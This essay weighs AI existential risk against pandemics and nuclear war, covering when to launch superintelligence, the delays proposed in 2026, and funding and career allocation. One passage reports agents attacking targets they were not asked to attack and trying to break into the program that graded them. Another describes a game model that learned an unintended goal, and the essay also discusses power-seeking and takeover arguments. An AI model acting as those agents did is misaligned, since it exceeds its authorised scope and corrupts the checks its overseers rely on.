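Even with a historical record, estimates of a risk can vary widely. Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 carries a 0.02–0.5% annual chance of leading to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Over a century, that is a 2–39% chance. The record also covers only the chance that a war starts, so any estimate of whether the war would lead to existential catastrophe depends on argument, as it does for AI.

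The case about AI relies entirely on argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) first describes the general worry that agents with the wrong goals and much greater intelligence than people would have reasons to seek power over them, then sets out a more specific argument in six premises. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to find a base rate by collecting classes of past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, while acknowledging that its arrival is in a real sense unprecedented.

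Researchers can test parts of the argument. In an experiment that Shulman and Thornley describe, a model learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. The result supports the premise that training can produce unintended goals, but it provides little evidence about whether a powerful system would succeed in taking over.

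One argument for discounting the AI estimate is that people cannot learn from their mistakes in forecasting such events. *A critique of The Precipice* says there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that experts often do worse than simple rules. A cautious reader might therefore give the AI argument a 20% chance of being sound and otherwise put the risk at 0.1%. The combined estimate would be about 2.1%, below Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics, and AI's share would drop from 53% to 19%.

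But this discount is unfair if it applies only to AI. No engineered pandemic has ever destroyed civilization either, and the estimates for "unforeseen" and "other" risks have even less evidence behind them. Cutting those three estimates by the same factor as AI's would bring AI's share back to about 50%. The pandemic estimate may deserve a smaller cut because laboratories have leaked pathogens and states have built biological weapons, but that evidence mostly concerns outbreaks far too small to cause an existential catastrophe.

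Discounting Ord's estimate because the argument might be wrong would also make it too low if he had already lowered it for that reason. Ignoring every danger without a track record would have meant giving nuclear war no weight in 1945, and it would always mean giving extinction no weight, since nobody would be left to record it.

*A critique of The Precipice* proposes relying less on probabilities and investing in resilience, such as food supplies, shelter and stores of knowledge that would help people recover from many kinds of disaster. Resilience is a sensible response to pandemics, nuclear war and unforeseen dangers, but it would help much less against an AI system that was still in control after the disaster. Choosing resilience because the AI estimate is uncertain would therefore in practice give AI less weight.

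The quality of the evidence matters more for some outcomes than for others. Ord's AI estimate would have to be 100 times too high for AI and nuclear war to pose equal existential risk, but only two times too high for them to be equally likely to kill billions of people.

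## Would a later arrival lower total risk?

Waiting for transformative AI adds background risk but gives people time to make AI safer. A year's delay lowers total existential risk if it reduces AI risk by more than it adds in background risk.

AI's share of the risk doesn't determine whether a later arrival would lower total risk. Suppose that transformative AI carries a 10% risk whenever it arrives, because preparation doesn't help, and that other risks end once it has arrived safely. AI makes up 93% of the risk if it arrives in 10 years, yet each further year of waiting raises total risk. If AI instead carries a 2% risk that falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, its share is lower, but waiting reduces total risk if the background rate is only 0.1% a year.

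### An estimate from 2022

To put numbers on this trade-off, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is below the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible without any alignment research, and above Ord's 10%, which allows for the safety work people will do this century. McAleese then assumed that each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so researchers would solve the problem in about 50 years.

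By Ord's estimates, natural hazards add only 0.0001% of existential risk a year. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage bring this to about 0.003%, so a year of research would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without building up much risk from them. Over that time, they would add about 3%. But on McAleese's assumptions, AI risk would reach zero after 50 years, so the remaining 950 years of waiting would not reduce it further.

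The case for building AI sooner is stronger when the risks from other new technologies are included. Engineered pandemics and Ord's two catch-all categories together carry a risk of about 8% this century. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive these dangers if it arrived before them. McAleese considers this the best argument for building it sooner, but notes that this would also leave less time for alignment research. McAleese prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If that worked, people could delay AI without facing the other new dangers in the meantime.

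McAleese compares the 8% with Ord's 10% for AI, and says that delay tends to help when AI risk is high relative to the other risks. Comparing these totals is misleading because 8% spread over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, under a tenth of the assumed yearly fall in AI risk. On these figures, waiting 50 years would cut total risk from 50% to about 4%.

Nearly all of that benefit depends on the guess that AI risk falls by one percentage point a year. McAleese expects progress to slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, and to speed up as more people join the field and study systems closer to the final one. McAleese guesses that these effects cancel out. But reducing the risk from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. If the risk fell each year by 2% of its current level, the first year would still remove one point, but AI risk after 50 years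 would be 18% instead of zero, and total risk would be about 22%.

McAleese argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough because different risks vary by several orders of magnitude. That holds for the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war, where the gap is 300-fold, but not when new technologies are included. If AI risk fell by 0.1 percentage points a year, waiting 50 years would lower total risk only from 50% to about 47%, a change much smaller than a factor of ten.

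### When to stop waiting

A short calculation gives a rule for any rate of progress. Let p(T) be the risk from AI if it arrives after T years, and b the background hazard rate. If other risks end once AI arrives safely, the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe is

W(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor shrinks by a fraction b each year. The second factor, the chance of a safe arrival, grows as AI risk falls. Waiting therefore helps as long as the chance of a safe arrival grows by a fraction greater than b each year, and the best time to stop waiting is when that fraction equals b. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites earlier work that reached the same condition.

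When AI risk is 50%, lowering it by one percentage point raises the chance of a safe arrival from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. When AI risk is 10%, the same reduction raises that chance from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of only 1.1%.

If AI risk keeps falling at a constant proportional rate r, waiting stops being worthwhile when

p = b/(r + b)

Suppose AI risk falls by 10% of its current level each year (r is about 0.105) and background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity should then launch the system when AI risk reaches just under 1%.

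The next table uses the background rate from Ord's estimates, 0.077% a year, and assumes that launching the system today would carry a 10% risk.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when AI risk is | Wait | Total risk | AI's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10% | 0 years | 10% | 100% |
| 1% of its level | 7.1% | 34 years | 9.5% | 73% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 46 years | 5.9% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 25 years | 2.6% | 27% |
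| 30% | 0.2% | 11 years | 1.0% | 21% |

Waiting is worthwhile for longest when AI risk falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting gains little. A delay that lowers total risk also lowers AI's share of it, partly because AI becomes safer and partly because there is more time for other dangers to cause a catastrophe. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, AI accounts for barely a quarter of the remaining risk.

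These results depend on how AI changes the other dangers. If half of the background risk would remain after AI arrived, waiting adds only half as much risk, since people would have faced that half anyway. The risk at which to launch in the 10% row then drops from 0.7% to under 0.4%. If AI systems that exist before transformative AI triple the background rate, the 0.7% rises to 2.1%.

Even a very dangerous system would eventually be worth launching if it could end all other risks and waiting no longer made it safer. A constant background risk of 0.077% a year accumulates to 50% after about 900 years. A permanent ban would therefore eventually be worse than launching a system that humanity had a slightly better than even chance of surviving, though nobody can know that the background rate would stay constant for so long.

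### Why a threatened government would launch sooner

The rule above uses the danger to humanity as a whole. A government may care more about its own survival, and many events could destroy a country without ending humanity's future. If a government thinks it faces a 1% chance each year of destruction in a nuclear war, and believes that superintelligence would protect it, then with AI risk falling by 10% a year, it would want to launch once AI risk reached about 9%. Humanity would be better served by waiting until AI risk fell to 1%.

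A safety improvement could therefore backfire. If a new method lowers AI risk from 12% to 6%, this government will launch at once. That raises total risk if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first with a system that carried a 2% risk, but lowers it if the government would otherwise have launched at 9%. Safety researchers therefore have some reason to consider, when they publish, who is close to building superintelligence, but this is no reason to give up safety research.

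### Counting the deaths of people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favors a much earlier arrival because it counts a different danger, the deaths that occur during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without treatment.

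In the paper's simplest calculation, people today have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching is then better than never launching, for the average person's life expectancy, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

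Waiting for a safer system is usually better than launching immediately at such a risk. Bostrom assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before superintelligence and a 0.07% chance afterwards. Writing these as m₀ and m₁, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespan should wait about 9 years, when the risk will be 19%. Someone who wants to minimize existential risk should wait about 38 years, assuming a background rate of 0.1%.

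The 19% threshold looks too high even for people alive today. A 2.5% chance of dying each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or about 0.8%. The model gives the right average lifespan but has too many people die early, so it overstates the harm of a short delay. With a yearly death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%, which would rise as the people now alive grew older.

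Bostrom also finds that giving less weight to benefits in the distant future lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. In his analysis, old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, because they are less likely to survive a delay.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the paper, but Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom promote speed while avoiding responsibility for the conclusion. Häggström also worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

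Häggström also doubts that most people value a longer life as the model assumes. He expects that few would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people care about what happens after their death, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people already alive. Häggström would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition Bostrom's paper never discusses.

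Working out what one moral view implies is reasonable, and Bostrom denies that the analysis supports any particular policy. But the paper's launch dates don't show whether delay lowers existential risk. The demand for consent raises a separate question, since it would apply even to a system that arrived at the ideal time with a 1% risk.

### How fast does preparation lower AI risk?

No one has measured how fast AI risk falls, and the rate probably changes as AI gets more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a pause in 2023 would have done little good. The models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that today's models reveal far more, and that "an extra year or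 two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come even later, once the first system capable of superintelligence exists but before its makers release it. They could then test the real system under restrictions and use it in safety research. Bostrom imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and several years at a more ordinary pace, after which little would be left to gain. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and pausing before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

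Suppose that AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 3% of its level each year before such a system exists, then by half in the first year afterwards. A year of delay before the system exists removes 0.3 percentage points of AI risk at the start, while a year of delay just after it exists removes up to 5. Either delay adds about 0.07 points of background risk, so the earlier one is still worthwhile, but people who can arrange only one year of delay would do better to use it once the system exists.

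That plan requires a developer to stop when it has the most to gain from continuing. It also assumes that a system is fairly safe until the developer releases it. Amodei describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded them. A more capable system might do serious damage while researchers were still studying it.

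The makers would also need to know when to end the pause. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% risk would pass three such tests 51% of the time, one with a 10% risk 73% of the time, and one with a 1% risk 97% of the time. Tests like these can expose a very risky system, but three passes would be weak evidence that AI risk had fallen to the 1% that the rule requires.

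Other forecasters doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. In the model, this means a smaller r and usually a longer wait. Even if Amodei is right that preparation has become more productive, he may underestimate how much of it is needed.

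### The delays proposed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the longest delay that has a detailed plan behind it. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios reports that companies in several countries would keep improving their systems slowly under a verified agreement. They would share everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let outsiders check the companies' safety work.

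A ten-year delay at Ord's background rate would add an existential risk of about 0.8%. If AI risk would otherwise be 10%, the delay lowers total risk as long as it brings AI risk below 9.3%. If AI risk fell by a tenth each year, it would be 3.5% after ten years, and total risk would drop from 10% to 4.2%. Background risk alone would make this delay a mistake only if Ord's estimates were badly wrong.

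Anthropic began a far smaller delay in November, when it postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

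Six weeks of background risk at Ord's rates is about 0.009%, so delaying transformative AI by six weeks would be worthwhile even if it lowered AI risk only from 10% to 9.99%. The actual delay is probably much shorter, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days for dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both the background risk and the time gained are then tiny, and most of any benefit would have to come from better security and from the people who changed jobs.

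Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to this idea. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

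Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog. The comparison is fair about how little time the wait gains. However, a short delay adds so little background risk that this risk is no reason to oppose it, and a company that practises waiting may find a longer wait easier to manage later.

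### Rivals and cheaper hardware

In this section so far, "delay" has meant that everyone's AI arrives later. A company that waits alone may let a rival launch first. Suppose that a careful company could launch now at an 8% risk or wait until the risk is 5%, and that its rival would launch at a 12% risk. If the rival has a 50% chance of launching during the wait, the average risk from waiting is 8.5%, which is higher than the risk from launching now. In this example, waiting lowers the risk only if the rival's chance is below about 43%.

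Leading AI companies have little room for such a wait because their leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement pointing out that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

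Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from this competition. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. They disagree largely about whether a deal with China is possible, and modeling background risk cannot settle that question.

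A long delay also gives hardware time to get cheaper. McAleese warns of a hardware overhang, in which powerful chips are so plentiful that many groups can build superintelligence once someone knows how. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, for example, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a ten-year delay would cost about $60 million at the end. Small teams with no safety staff could afford it, and inspectors would have far more places to watch. Bostrom adds that if companies resumed at full speed after a pause, AI could advance rapidly before people had learned to live with weaker systems.

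Limits on chip production would reduce the overhang, and a slow, supervised advance like the one in *AI 2040* would give people some experience with each new generation of AI. But a stricter agreement needs stricter enforcement, which Bostrom worries could push research into secret or military programmes, or create a system of control that leads to dictatorship.

How much these side effects matter again depends on how fast AI risk falls. If it falls by 10% of its level each year, the side effects would have to add nearly 6 percentage points of existential risk to cancel the benefit of a ten-year delay. If it falls by only 1% a year, the delay lowers total risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, and even a slightly more dangerous race would outweigh that reduction.

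## Should work on other risks shrink as transformative AI approaches?

If transformative AI is close, slow projects to reduce the risk of pandemics and nuclear war lose much of their value, assuming those dangers end when AI arrives. Quick projects lose less, and some work on other dangers becomes more valuable because it also makes AI's arrival safer. AI's share of existential risk alone isn't enough to decide how to divide effort, because the value of another dollar or researcher also depends on what the work costs, how likely it is to succeed, how soon it takes effect, what skills people have, and how much others already do.

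The value of extra funding depends heavily on current spending. If every doubling of a field's budget removes the same amount of risk, an extra dollar achieves half as much after the budget doubles and a sixth as much after it grows sixfold. AI's share of existential risk could therefore rise while the case for giving the next dollar to work on AI risk weakened.

### Years of protection

A project against another danger protects people from the time it takes effect until the danger ends. If the danger ends when transformative AI arrives, the number of years of protection is

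T − d

where T is the number of years until AI arrives and d is the number of years the project needs before it works. If d is larger than T, the project gives no protection at all.

A project that takes eight years to complete gives 42 years of protection before AI arrives if AI is 50 years away, but only 2 if AI is 10 years away. The protection is 21 times shorter even though the wait for AI is only five times shorter, because the project takes eight years in both cases. The danger shrinks much less than the protection does. If nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year, the chance of one before AI arrives is 22% over 50 years and 5% over 10.

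Faster projects lose less of their value if AI arrives early. A one-year project gives 9 years of protection if AI arrives in 10 years, 4.5 times as much as the eight-year project. If AI arrives in 50 years, it gives 49 years, only 17% more than the eight-year project. Expecting AI early is therefore a reason to switch to faster work within a field, for example from designing new vaccines to stockpiling protective equipment, before it is a reason to leave the field.

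The 21-fold fall also depends on other risks ending completely. The next table shows protection over 100 years, measured in years at today's level of background risk, if the eight-year project keeps working throughout and humanity survives AI's arrival.

| Background risk left after AI arrives | AI arrives in 10 years | AI arrives in 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 42 years | 21 |
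| A tenth | 11 years | 47 years | 4.3 |
| Half | 47 years | 67 years | 1.4 |
| All | 92 years | 92 years | 1 |

If even a tenth of the risk remains, the 21-fold difference shrinks to about fourfold. What people do before transformative AI may also matter afterwards for reasons other than its effect on AI, though some people assume it won't. Countries, religions and political systems survived the Industrial Revolution, and earlier campaigns for democracy and against slavery changed the world that followed. Treaties and well-ventilated buildings might likewise survive the arrival of transformative AI.

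Uncertainty about the arrival date further weakens the argument. On the dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, an eight-year project that starts in 2027 gives an average of about 35 years of protection over the following century, even if other risks end when transformative AI arrives. Planning around the panel's median date of 2050 would give only 15 years. The average is higher because it includes late arrivals and a 20% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive. That 20% chance contributes just over half of the 35 years. Someone who gives even odds to arrival in 2027 and otherwise accepts the panel's dates would halve the 35 years, which is a large reduction but much smaller than a factor of 21.

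To help against the first dangerous AI system, work on AI has to finish before that system arrives. An eight-year project on controlling AI systems would be too late if the system arrived in seven years. If the project finishes in time, its benefit at arrival can be just as large after 10 years as after 50. Moving the arrival from 50 years away to 10 removes 95% of the value of an eight-year project against other dangers, but may remove none of the value of the AI project. The earlier arrival could even make the AI project more valuable, since others would have less time to make the same discovery.

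Even two years of protection from other risks before AI arrives can be worth a great deal. If the time of perils hypothesis is true and aligned AI ends the danger, preventing a catastrophe just before AI arrives could save millions of years of human life. Work on AI protects the same future, so this doesn't change which work ranks first.

### The case for concentrating on AI

Longtermists want humanity to survive and the things they value, such as knowledge or happy lives, to grow. Those who favour concentrating on AI argue that it will determine both. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, while an aligned one could speed up progress and help people settle other planets. They think no other danger combines such a large downside with such a large upside. Spreading effort over several causes makes sense when work on each is about equally valuable, but they think work on AI is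 so much more valuable that it would remain the best choice even after many more people took it up.

They also doubt that a pandemic or nuclear war would kill everyone. If 1,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800 times as many people as needed. They tell people who say their skills lie elsewhere that AI work needs politicians, managers, psychologists and writers as well as programmers. Some of them think even most longtermists trained in biology should switch to AI.

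Critics agree that AI may be the largest danger but think this goes too far. Someone well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce existential risk more by doing that than by moving to AI. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics, so a biologist should keep working on pandemics if they could remove more than three times as large a fraction of that risk as of the AI risk. For nuclear war the factor is 100, which few people could meet. It drops to about 17 if nuclear war also adds half a percentage point of risk by leaving survivors more vulnerable.

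A disaster could also end humanity's long-term prospects even if millions lived through it, because the survivors might never recover. The lack of a plausible public story in which a pathogen kills everyone is weak evidence that the risk is tiny, although supporters of the AI-first view sometimes ask for such a story and cite its absence. Biosecurity researchers have good reason to keep a detailed story private, because it might help an attacker.

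80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would put most of its effort into AI. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that people had a chance to influence it before governments settled on laws. The announcement originally said "AGI by 2030", but the organisation changed the wording in early 2026 because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. A later date strengthens the case for other work, though five more years would make a difference only to projects that take effect fairly soon.

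80,000 Hours still doesn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. Its list of the world's most pressing problems explains that a person could have 100 times the impact in work that suits them better, and that each new person adds less as a field fills up. It also says AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top of the list for someone who cared only about people alive today, if they expected transformative AGI by about 2030.

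The organisation now does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledges that its shift will make those areas more neglected. It would welcome a new group that advised people on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. If many organisations made the same shift at once, they could leave too few people working on everything else, even if each was right about AI's importance.

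### Does AI make other work pointless?

A more extreme view is that AI makes other work useless. One argument is that aligned AI will solve the other problems better than people can. But even if it does so in five years, preventing deaths until then is still worthwhile. The same reasoning would make much AI safety research pointless, since future AI systems could do that better too.

A solution also has to get from the laboratory into use. Doctors have excellent treatments for HIV, but political decisions in the United States cut the money and clinics that delivered them to patients abroad. Such cuts could cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, according to one projection. AI is more likely to solve a problem by itself when nobody benefits from keeping it. No industry profits from malaria, but meat companies can use AI to make factory farms more profitable while their opponents use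 it to develop substitutes.

Existential risks also differ in how easily a future AI could reduce them. Nobody gains from an asteroid impact, so AI might deal with asteroids fairly easily once people agree on who controls the technology. Nuclear arsenals have powerful supporters, and each side would have its own AI, so diplomacy is harder to leave to a future system than vaccine design.

The opposite argument, that nothing else will matter because misaligned AI will kill everyone, needs a very high estimate of AI risk, far above Ord's. Work whose benefits come after AI arrives keeps 90% of its expected value if AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects, and 10% if the chance is 90%. A full-scale nuclear war would also destroy much of what people are working for, yet few people conclude that all other work should stop. The argument also doesn't cover catastrophes that leave people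 alive under a permanent dictatorship, in which earlier work on political freedom could matter more.

A third argument is that AI will change the world so much that people should save their resources and wait. Waiting nearly always brings better information, so that benefit can't justify waiting in every case. While work is paused, experts find other jobs, and governments lose the people who know how to run an inspection or contain an outbreak. If nobody can predict whether AI will help or harm a project, the two possibilities may roughly cancel out. The uncertainty also applies to AI safety work, since today's methods may not fit future systems.

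Past predictions of total change also give reason for caution. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of these happened. Nuclear weapons transformed war between great powers, but older kinds of diplomacy and conventional forces still mattered. AI could be different because it might take over the research and decision-making that people relied on to adapt to nuclear weapons.

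These replies rebut the claim that other work is useless, but they are weaker against the milder claim that transformative AI cuts the value of other work by 50–90%. Consider a biosecurity project that would do twice as much good as an AI project if transformative AI didn't reduce its value. After a 70% cut, it would do only 60% as much good. People who reject the extreme claim could therefore still have reason to move most of their money to AI work.

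### Outweighed without being undercut

A stronger objection from critics of these replies is that AI could be important enough for AI projects to do far more good than other work, even if AI leaves the value of that work unchanged. A project that would save 1,000 lives is no less valuable because another would save 10,000, but a donor with money for only one should choose the second.

Defenders of work on other risks reply that they were asking whether AI undermines that work, a narrower question than which work is best. They agree that AI projects may turn out to be better value, but want this shown for particular projects. They also point out that AI can make some other work more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons do limited good while few attackers know how to use those ingredients. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the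 main obstacle, and the controls become much more useful.

The critics are right that other work can still have value without deserving its current budget. But a large estimate of AI risk isn't enough to justify cutting that budget. The decision should depend on how much risk the next project in each area would remove. Some AI projects might remove a great deal, while others might remove none or even speed up dangerous systems. A good biosecurity project can therefore remove more risk than a mediocre AI project, even if the best AI project would remove more than either.

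### Reasons to do more before AI arrives

The years before transformative AI may be more dangerous than the present. If AI systems tripled the background risk, two years of protection would remove as much risk as six years do at today's level. The value of the eight-year project would then fall sevenfold, instead of 21-fold, if transformative AI arrived in 10 years rather than 50. A one-year project would do better, because its 9 years of protection would count as 27.

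A war or pandemic could also change how people build AI. Governments at war would be less likely to share safety research or agree on limits, and more likely to use systems before testing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a great-power war has a 5% chance of starting before transformative AI arrives, and that it would raise the existential risk from AI from 10% to 20%. Preventing the war would then remove 0.5 percentage points of AI risk, five times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. A diplomat who helped prevent it could therefore reduce AI risk more than many AI researchers do, even without ever working on AI.

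Some disasters could instead reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development and giving researchers more time, although few people would expect survivors in a devastated world to use that time well. Survivors might also build AI under harsher governments with worse values.

Career advice has moved towards treating these dangers together. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) reclassified nuclear weapons as part of the problem of great-power conflict, since the worst great-power wars are those that could turn nuclear. Funders have also begun to pay for work that covers both nuclear weapons and AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes grants to seven organisations that study how AI, cyber tools and activity in space affect nuclear risk.

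Biological defences are the clearest example of work that reduces both AI risk and other risks, because they protect against a pathogen whoever or whatever made it. The OpenAI Foundation funds defences against natural and AI-enabled outbreaks in the same programme as AI model safety. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access, which the laboratory can't spend on staff or equipment.

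Projects that defend against pathogens can also reduce AI risk, since a misaligned system might use a pathogen. But it may not need one, so these projects deserve extra credit only for reducing the part of AI risk that depends on pathogens.

### Where the money and people have gone

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders in the field, has increased its funding for biosecurity almost as fast as its funding for AI. It advises wealthy donors and directs money for them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its commitments.

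| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

The funder's budget for AI has grown about sixfold in two years, and its budget for biosecurity has grown at least fivefold. In both 2024 and 2025, it gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity. AI would get three times as much as biosecurity if budgets were proportional to Ord's estimates of each risk. But other funders and governments also pay for biosecurity, and 80,000 Hours estimates that total spending on preventing engineered pandemics is $1–2 billion a year.

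The increase in AI funding didn't require cuts to other causes. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, after raising its total by more than 50%. The organization also plans to spend significantly more on global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. While total giving grows this fast, AI can receive a larger share without other causes receiving less.

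Such rapid growth in spending may weaken the case for the next AI safety grant. If spending by all funders grew sixfold from 2024 to 2026 and each doubling still removed the same amount of risk, an extra dollar in 2026 would remove a sixth as much risk as in 2024. It would remove more than that if newer models let researchers learn more from each experiment, or if larger budgets paid for work that small ones could not.

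Nuclear funding is much smaller. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, put philanthropic spending on nuclear security at about $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020. The MacArthur Foundation provided 45% of that, and its withdrawal left a gap of roughly $21 million a year. In April 2025 several funders launched a joint fund with $10.2 million to spend over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Even if all of that money was new, it would fill only about a quarter of the gap.

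Promising projects have gone unfunded as a result. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that 12 of nearly 500 applications received a total of $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the funders had found more than $68 million worth of promising proposals, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount. Carnegie separately announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations in January 2026 (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone.

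Whether this gap is too large depends on which outcomes a donor wants to prevent. Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is a hundredth of his estimate for AI. A hundredth of Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending is about $10 million, roughly the size of these nuclear programmes, so the spending is roughly in proportion to existential risk. But he thinks a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an AI catastrophe. A donor who wants to prevent billions of deaths, and who thinks money works equally well in both fields, would find nuclear work badly underfunded.

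The number of people working on AI safety has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research. The count probably misses dozens of organisations. Wider definitions give larger numbers. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, and 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 work on reducing risks from AI.

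Money has grown faster than the supply of experienced people. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do. A donor can fund AI and biosecurity at the same time, but a researcher who moves from biosecurity to AI leaves a vacancy. If that researcher has spent 20 years learning how to contain outbreaks, a larger biosecurity grant may not be enough to replace them before transformative AI arrives.
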